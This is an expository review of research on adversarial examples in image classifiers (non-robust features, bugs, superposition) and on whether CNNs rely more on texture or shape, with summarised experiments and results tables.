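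The paper's title led many readers to think that the team attributed all adversarial examples to non-robust features. The team rejected that reading in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They had claimed that fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because a network without bugs would still use brittle patterns that help it classify images. They had not claimed that adversarial examples can never be bugs, such as the results of overfitting. Nor had they claimed that the data alone are to blame, since some kinds of network may learn a pattern in the data that others do not.

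### Attacks that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), one of the comments they were answering, describes a way to make adversarial examples without useful features. Ordinary PGD lowers the attacked network's loss for the target label. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and made each step also lower their loss for the correct label. The attack therefore searches for an image that fools the attacked network but that the other ten still classify correctly.

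Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets, using both kinds of perturbation at ε = 8/255. The table's first two columns show how often the attacks produced the target label on the attacked network and on a newly trained one. The last two show how a classifier trained on the wrongly labelled images did on ordinary test images. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Attacked network | New network | Correct label after training | Shifted label after training |
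|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The new attack fooled the network it targeted almost every time but rarely fooled others, and a classifier trained on its images learned only to give visible objects the wrong names. Even when the images were made with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's classifier gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. How strongly a network prefers faint patterns to visible ones evidently depends on details of the attack and the training.

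Nakkiran also built a task of telling almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, which has no non-robust features under any sensible definition. A simple rule could still separate them after nearly any change short of turning one into the other. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and a network trained until it had memorised them would change its answer on almost any test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped early, so the vulnerability in this case came from overfitting.

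Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results, and pointed out that the non-transferring attacks support their explanation of transfer, since classifiers also learned nothing from those perturbations. Nakkiran's criticism of their definition of non-robust features is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same value on every real photograph and differs only on perturbed images. Under the definition, every dataset therefore has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem and argued that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions express. That seems right, because a classifier trained with fixed targets could not have learned the correct labels from artificial features of this kind.

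### Telling features from bugs

An attacker running PGD may exploit features, bugs or both. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much their attacks exploited each. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights, then scored how much the four networks' average answer changed between the original image and the altered one. A score of 1 means the two answers differ as much as they would for two ordinary photographs, one from each category. A score near 0 means the other networks' average answer hardly changed, which suggests a bug in the attacked network.

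They also checked the distinction with a test that didn't involve other networks. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the images and varied their colours, so any feature the network had learned should mostly survive such changes. They made two sets of attacks at ε = 16/255, one with ordinary PGD and one with Nakkiran's method, and applied the same random changes to both. The ordinary attacks still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring attacks from Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the true label 85.7% of the time. However, fewer perturbations can fool one network while sparing several others, and this constraint alone might make the attacks easier to disrupt.

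The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10 and so were probably bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that lowers the loss under small changes to the weights rather than to the image. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| ε | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
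| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

Attacks mostly exploit bugs when they are very small and features when they are larger. At 8/255, the usual size in tests on CIFAR-10, almost every successful attack on an ordinary network used features. SAM made bugs rarer, but manipulating features still took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value, the same as without SAM. After adversarial training, it took 0.051. The two weaknesses therefore seem at least partly separate, since a training method can reduce one without reducing the other.

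The score measures how other networks react, so it can't be independent evidence that features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues add that features and bugs probably lie on a continuous scale.

### Useful for labelling, and perhaps for little else

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether "feature" is the right word, arguing that a real feature should help a network whatever it is learning to do. They made robustified and non-robust training sets by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match two altered versions of the same image, to fill in missing patches or to remove added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy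 by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 categories, the corresponding figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Attacks also transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design.

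Li and colleagues go too far when they compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network learns to associate it with a label. A backdoor mark doesn't occur in ordinary photographs, whereas the classifiers in the relabelling experiment had to find their faint patterns in unaltered test images. But the results do narrow the claim, because networks trained for other purposes make little use of these patterns, even though the patterns predict labels. The results also limit the explanation of transfer, which seems to depend on two networks having been trained on similar tasks as well as similar data.

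Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained classifiers on wrongly labelled images, from which the classifiers should have learned only non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. With fixed targets, they scored 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected by chance, but 22 to 24% on the nine ImageNet groups, about twice the chance level. This suggests some overlap, at least in the larger images, which would help explain why robustified images still contain brittle features.

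### Three features in two dimensions

None of this explains what happens inside a network when a perturbation succeeds. A more recent account starts from how networks store information. In this account, a feature is something a network represents internally as a direction among the numbers in one of its layers. A layer of 512 numbers can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one image, so they rarely interfere with each other.

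Suppose a layer has two numbers and has to store three features, with these directions:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (0, 1)
- wheels: (−0.6, 0.8)

To store an image, the network multiplies each direction by the amount of that feature in the image and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two stored numbers by the two numbers of that feature's direction and adds the products. With a for the amounts and v for the directions, the reading for feature j is

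reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is interference, and it disappears only if the other features are absent or at right angles to j. An image with 1 unit of cat, 0.7 of dog and no wheels is stored as (1, 0.7). These are the cat and dog readings, so the label is "cat". If an attacker adds 0.3 units of wheels, the stored numbers become (1 − 0.18, 0.7 + 0.24), or (0.82, 0.94), and the label changes to "dog", even though the image still contains more cat than anything else. If each feature had its own dimension, the readings would be 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the label would still be "cat".

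Adding one unit of dog raises the dog reading by 1 relative to the cat reading, while adding one unit of wheels raises it by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The most effective feature for the attacker is therefore unrelated to either animal, which may be why perturbations look like noise. The attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how crowded they are. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, each reading would fall by half the total of the other two amounts. The feature with the largest amount would then always have the largest reading, and this attack would fail.

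### Evidence for superposition

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small networks with a known correct answer for every input. Each input held evidence for several classes, and the network had to name the class with the most evidence after compressing the input in a narrow layer. PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the direction expected from the interference, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

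Results from the same networks suggest another reason why attacks transfer. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to occur together, fewer arrangements were possible. With the strongest pattern of this kind, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

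The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer into vision transformers and measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the interference between classes predicted these side effects well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). But the two-dimensional version was much less accurate, labelling only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with plenty of dimensions.

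In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Superposition and robustness affected each other in these networks. Those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

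Gorton and Lewis could neither control superposition nor measure it directly in ResNet-18, a full-size image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features from a long learned list. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of the classifier, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because a network that keeps less detail might also be easier to approximate. PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of the learned features in the last group of layers as ordinary images did, as one would expect if the attacks work by combining many small interferences.

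*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work with non-robust features. The networks were again small, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but 30 features were strong and 70 weak, to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features in all four conditions tested, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them. Fewer features need less overlap, which would explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. But the weak features were only a thirtieth as strong as the others, so an attack could easily overwhelm them, and the task had no labels for them to predict. The result shows that the two accounts can fit together, but it doesn't establish that they do in real classifiers.

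### What would separate the accounts

In both the non-robust features account and the superposition account, ordinary attacks exploit something that networks learned from their data, attacks transfer because similar training produces similar weaknesses, and adversarial training changes which features a network uses. The accounts differ on whether a network with enough room to give every feature its own dimension would still be vulnerable. It should be if brittle patterns in the data are the cause, but it should be mostly safe if superposition is the main cause.

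The small networks of Stevinson and colleagues were safe, but their task contained no brittle patterns. A decisive test would vary the amount of superposition in a real image classifier while keeping its training data and accuracy the same, but Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this.

The relabelling experiment could provide another test. Gorton and Lewis attribute its result to perturbations that contain interfering combinations of features useful to the network. But if an attack turns "cat" into "dog" by adding wheels, a classifier trained on the result should learn that wheels go with dogs, which won't help it with ordinary photographs. In small networks whose features are all known, researchers could build wrongly labelled training sets from perturbations that leave the target's own feature untouched. If classifiers trained on those sets still learned the correct labels,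 superposition could account for Ilyas and colleagues' result. If they didn't, that result would depend on perturbations that add real features of the target category.

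## The cat with elephant skin, a test of texture against shape

People can easily see both the outline of a cat and the wrinkles of elephant skin, whereas they overlook the patterns in an adversarial perturbation. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the two in one picture to test which a classifier would follow. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It labelled the composite "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by "indri" (a kind of lemur) with 26.4% and "black swan" with 9.6%. The other 997 labels, including every kind of cat, together received about 0.1%.

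Many researchers had assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The cat with elephant skin suggested that texture might matter more. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another.

### How style transfer works

The composites were made with a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to repaint photographs in the manner of Van Gogh or Munch. The method uses a trained CNN to measure content and texture separately.

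The content of a photograph is the list of responses in one of the CNN's deep layers. Early layers record almost every pixel, while deep layers mostly keep the objects and their arrangement. For texture, the method records which filters tend to respond in the same places. With Fᵢₖ for the response of filter i at position k, the entry for filters i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ FᵢₖFⱼₖ, summed over all positions k

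Suppose one filter responds to wrinkles and another to grey, and an image has four positions. If the responses are (2, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0), the entry for the two filters is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Moving the wrinkled grey patches elsewhere leaves it at 7, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the positions. If wrinkles and grey never occur at the same position, the entry is 0. The entries therefore describe what a surface looks like up close but not where anything is.

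The composite starts as random noise. At each step, the computer calculates

loss = α × (difference from the cat's content) + β × (difference from the elephant skin's texture)

and changes the pixels to lower it, using the input gradient as an adversarial attack does. Usually no image matches both targets exactly, so the weights α and β determine which one the result resembles more.

### The images and the viewers

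Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly skin or fur, and those for manufactured objects showed many of the same object together, such as shelves full of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly, so a wrong answer on a composite could not be due to a network failing to recognise one of the original pictures. They made five composites for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, which gave 1,280 images. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

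Ten people viewed the images in a dark booth. Each trial began with a small square to look at for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern for another 200. The noise was meant to cut short further processing in the brain, which would have given people an advantage over networks that process an image in a single pass. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions, and told participants that no answer was right or wrong. For the networks, the researchers converted the thousand ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories.

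### Calculating shape bias

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) report both figures for this calculation for their own ResNet-50. Its answers matched the shape category for 11.7% of the composites and the texture category for 48.4%. The remaining 39.9% matched neither and are excluded, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

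A network's shape bias can therefore rise without the network recognising many more shapes. When Hermann and colleagues filtered half of the training images to emphasise edges, shape bias rose to 24.8%. Shape answers increased by only 1.1 points, while texture answers fell by 9.5.

The table shows the results of Geirhos and colleagues as percentages. The last two columns give accuracy on black silhouettes and edge drawings of the original objects, where guessing would score about 6%.

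| Viewer | Shape bias | Silhouettes | Edge drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 75 | 87 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 44 | 40 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 49 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 54 | 18 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 48 | 24 |

People almost always chose the shape, while all four networks chose the texture more often. Many of the composites were hard for both people and networks, which the shape bias figures don't show.

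In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the texture to fit the object's silhouette and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Style transfer also spreads texture over the background, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) confirms that removing the background texture changes the measured bias.

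### Filled silhouettes and small patches

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already tested VGG-19, a network closely related to VGG-16, on 40 silhouettes filled with another object's texture, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. The network's top label matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31, including an aeroplane with otter fur that it labelled a hatchet.

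When Baker and colleagues compared only the confidence in the two relevant labels, the texture label scored higher for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label scored higher for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. They suggest that texture is a better guide to animals because leopards nearly all have similar fur, while sofas come in many fabrics. Animals also change their outline when they move.

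A classifier could rely mainly on texture only if texture carried enough information to classify photographs. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that small patches carry a great deal of this information. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that score each small patch separately for every label and average the scores. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one. Patches 17 pixels square were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy.

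The most influential patches were often odd. BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose for photos with their catch. BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using global shape, meaning an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts, but they don't prove that ordinary CNNs work the same way. Brendel and Bethge found that distant parts of an image interacted little in VGG-16 but more in deeper, more accurate networks.

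### Preferring texture without ignoring shape

Baker and colleagues went further and concluded that networks trained on ImageNet "do not appear to represent global shape at all". Their main evidence came from six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, meaning the correct label was among its top five. When they rearranged the parts of the silhouettes, the network still recognised five of the six, while people who saw them for one second recognised 28%. When they instead gave the silhouettes jagged edges, the network recognised none and people recognised 92%.

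This is good evidence that VGG-19 relied on local shape, meaning the contours and small parts of an object. The claim about global shape is harder to support with six images and one network. Rearranging the parts also more than halved the network's average confidence in the correct label, so their arrangement may have made some difference.

A cue-conflict test measures only which cue prevails when shape and texture disagree, so it can't show that a network ignores shape. The networks in the table recognised about half of the silhouettes, which have no surface texture apart from solid black. They did poorly on edge drawings, perhaps partly because such drawings look so little like the photographs the networks learned from.

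Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of a late layer to name either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier named the shape correctly 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks therefore held a lot of information about shape that had little influence on their answers. Some of it disappeared in the last few steps before the output. The experiment doesn't establish whether this information was about global shape or only about local contours. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) and other critiques have also questioned whether the cue-conflict test reliably measures a network's preference for shape or texture.

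### Training on repainted photographs

If networks rely on texture because it predicts ImageNet labels, making texture useless for that should push them towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the new set, called Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape. They used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one that made the test images, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks.

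Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. BagNets provided a check that the repainting had removed the useful local patterns. The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct label was among the top five predictions, when training and test images were of the same kind.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
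| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Patches nine pixels wide were nearly useless for classifying the repainted images, so the full ResNet-50 trained on those images must have used larger structures. It also worked on ordinary photographs, placing the correct label among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of repainted ones.

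The new training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only the network's top label, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original network, and also improved a detector built on the network.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the human ability to cope with rain, snow and other distortions to reliance on shape, and the network trained on repainted images did handle most kinds of added distortion better than the ordinary network. But it did slightly worse on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, scoring 77.3 against the ordinary network's 76.7, where lower is better. A high shape bias was evidently not enough by itself to improve the score, though training on both sets of images together lowered it to 69.3.

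### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is easier than shape for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on composites, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. In one set, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the design of a CNN does not seem to prevent it from classifying by shape.

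Ordinary training, however, discourages networks from relying on shape, because it usually shows them a random crop of each photograph to add variety. The crop may cover as little as 8% of the area, and a crop that small often contains fur but seldom the outline of a cat. Using only central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Changes to colour and sharpness also helped, perhaps because they make surface detail less reliable. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. Figures are percentages for ResNet-50.

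| Change to training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Distort colours | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Add blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Add noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Apply the distortions more often | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Train three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The network came to classify images more by shape than by texture, even though its training included no repainted photographs. This time, the share of all composites it classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%.

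The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered versions of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. But ordinary training with SimCLR's image alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of the difference. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, the operation that transformers use to exchange information between positions, made little difference (20.2% compared with 23.2%).

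### Transformers and models trained with text

Full vision transformers (ViTs) had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs in both *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The highest figure for a ViT comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), which reports a shape bias of 87% for a model trained on about four billion images and then on ImageNet. The model differed from the earlier CNNs in size, training data and design, so the result can't show which difference raised the shape bias.

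A higher shape bias doesn't make a model more human in every way. In the first of the two 2021 comparisons, the ViT had the higher shape bias, but ResNet's overall pattern of errors was closer to that of humans. Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture, and these can be very unlike the mistakes people make.

Training with captions may also make models rely more on shape. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found less texture bias in CLIP models than in comparable models trained with labels, though its best CLIP model still reached only 46.4%. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), further training on ImageNet weakened CLIP's shape bias, unless that training also matched images with text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape on smaller composites when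 language guided an image model's training.

Most models that answer questions about images in words rely more on shape than on texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the composites to such models from 2023 and 2024 and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, except for GPT-4V, which scored 47.9% and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. In the three models whose confidences they examined, nearly all the confidence went to one option. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two options were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images, so the category of the losing cue was usually not even the second choice.

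Rewording the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. Moving a model towards texture was usually easier than moving it further towards shape. People also shift only partly towards texture. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten participants to ignore shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell to about 70%, still higher than that of most of these models under a neutral prompt.

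### A training schedule based on infant vision

Babies see a blurred, pale and low-contrast world that sharpens over years, whereas networks are trained on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that imitate human visual development. They used decades of experiments on human eyesight to estimate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. They degraded the training images to match, but always tested the networks on sharp images. In one version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life.

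They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the version that most favoured shape reached 90%. These shape-bias figures appear to be medians over the 16 categories, so they are only roughly comparable with figures calculated as shares of all answers.

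Lu and colleagues call this the strongest reliance on shape reported to date. That is doubtful, since Gavrikov and colleagues had already noted that classifiers built from image generators rely on shape about as much as humans do.

Earlier work on simulating infant vision in networks had concentrated on blur, but contrast had a larger effect on shape bias. A network trained with only the development of contrast sensitivity had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for one trained with only the development of sharpness. Low-contrast detail in a photograph is mostly texture, while the strongest contrasts tend to follow the edges of objects, so a network that initially gets only strong contrasts has little texture to learn from. The network chose shape less often when the researchers shuffled the order of the same degradations.

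They also tested the networks on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes, which a viewer can find only by combining distant parts of the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images. A network trained on restyled photographs identified it in 14.3%, although such networks are among the most shape-biased on cue-conflict images. The network with the strongest version of the diet reached 36.2%. Choosing the cat over the elephant skin apparently requires much less sensitivity to global shape than finding a figure whose parts are scattered across a landscape.

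## Shuffled, blurred and isolated cues, and the dispute over texture bias

The cat with elephant skin shows which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture conflict. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always agree, so such composites don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose without one of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reverses the title of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues. It distinguishes a network's preference for one cue over another in a conflict from its reliance on a cue, which is the accuracy it loses when that cue is missing. To measure reliance, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed shape, texture or colour from photographs and left the rest as intact as they could.

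### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues criticised the original test on three grounds. First, some of its textures also contained shape cues. The texture for a manufactured object often came from a picture of many such objects, so a boat repainted with "chair" texture contains recognisable pieces of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to their contours. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background, which gave it a larger area than the shape, and CNNs add up evidence across the whole image. Third, the human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

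The control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues showed that the background matters. The effect of the icons is unknown. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their experiment but did not repeat the conflict test with those names.

People also had trouble with the impure textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the composites. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore exist because people couldn't identify some of the textures.

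### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered each one in four ways:

- To remove global shape, they cut it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels square.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which gives pieces about 37 pixels square.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges.
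- To remove colour, they converted it to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and either chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total confidence.

The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

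| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
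| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 was about as accurate on images with reduced texture as on coarsely shuffled ones, but fine shuffling cut its accuracy by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, fine shuffling reduced accuracy more than the texture-reducing filter did in 88% of them. The exceptions included zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, which are mostly pattern.

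BagNets classify well from patches 33 pixels square, so small pieces of a photograph still contain plenty of evidence, and ResNet-50 must depend on something larger than the pieces. But fine shuffling destroys the overall arrangement as well as the contours, so ResNet-50's loss of accuracy isn't due to local shape alone. Coarse shuffling is a weak test of global shape, because a piece 75 pixels square can hold a dog's whole head. People lost only 3.5% of their accuracy in that condition, which few would take as evidence that people don't use global shape.

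Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the image. To check how much these edges matter, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54.0%, and full shuffling reduced it to 6.9%. The false edges explain a good part of the loss but not all of it. The copied lines also interrupt real contours, so the effect of adding false edges is hard to separate from the effect of breaking real ones.

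The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same layers and differ only in training. The modern version trained for 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 100, with photographs blended together, patched with pieces of other photographs or partly erased. This raised the share of its original accuracy that it kept on finely shuffled images from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes resemble shuffling, so the modern version may have done better partly because it had trained on similar images. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had modern training but did no better than the standard ResNet-50. CLIP's results were closest to people's, but its training on captions may not be the reason, since it also had far more training images than most of the others.

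### Making the removals equally severe

The four alterations differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues used an image's local contrast and fine detail to measure how much texture survived, and how well its edges matched the original's to measure how much shape survived. At settings close to those in the experiment, the filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. Fine shuffling left all the texture but only 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling does more damage.

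Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. The earlier scores can't provide it. Moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, although anyone can still recognise the object. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how well the categories remained separate:

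1. Describe every unaltered photograph by hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales and positions.
2. Find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Divide the spread between categories by the spread within them, and call the result J.
4. Calculate J for the altered photographs using the same combinations.

The damage is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

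where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25.

They compared Gaussian blur, which smooths the whole image, with grid distortion, which bends it. At similar values of the index, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They take this as a sign that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

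The matching may not be what reversed the result. In a pilot test with one fixed setting of each alteration, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Jiang and colleagues had replaced both main alterations, and each replacement favours their conclusion. Gaussian blur weakens edges more than the bilateral filter does, and distortion bends contours without cutting them. Their index also depends on where details are in the image, so distortion may raise it just by moving them. They acknowledge that the result holds only for these alterations, networks and measurements.

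### Tissue samples and farmland

Burgert and colleagues also ran their test on other kinds of images, training ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. The composites can't be used for these, because classifying a skin lesion with the texture of a clock wouldn't give a meaningful result.

Removing colour did the most consistent harm to the medical networks, except on a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. It is sensible for a network to learn to use colour in stained tissue and skin photographs, where it carries diagnostic information. The filter that reduces texture did moderate harm on images of tissue and blood cells but little on images of retinas and skin.

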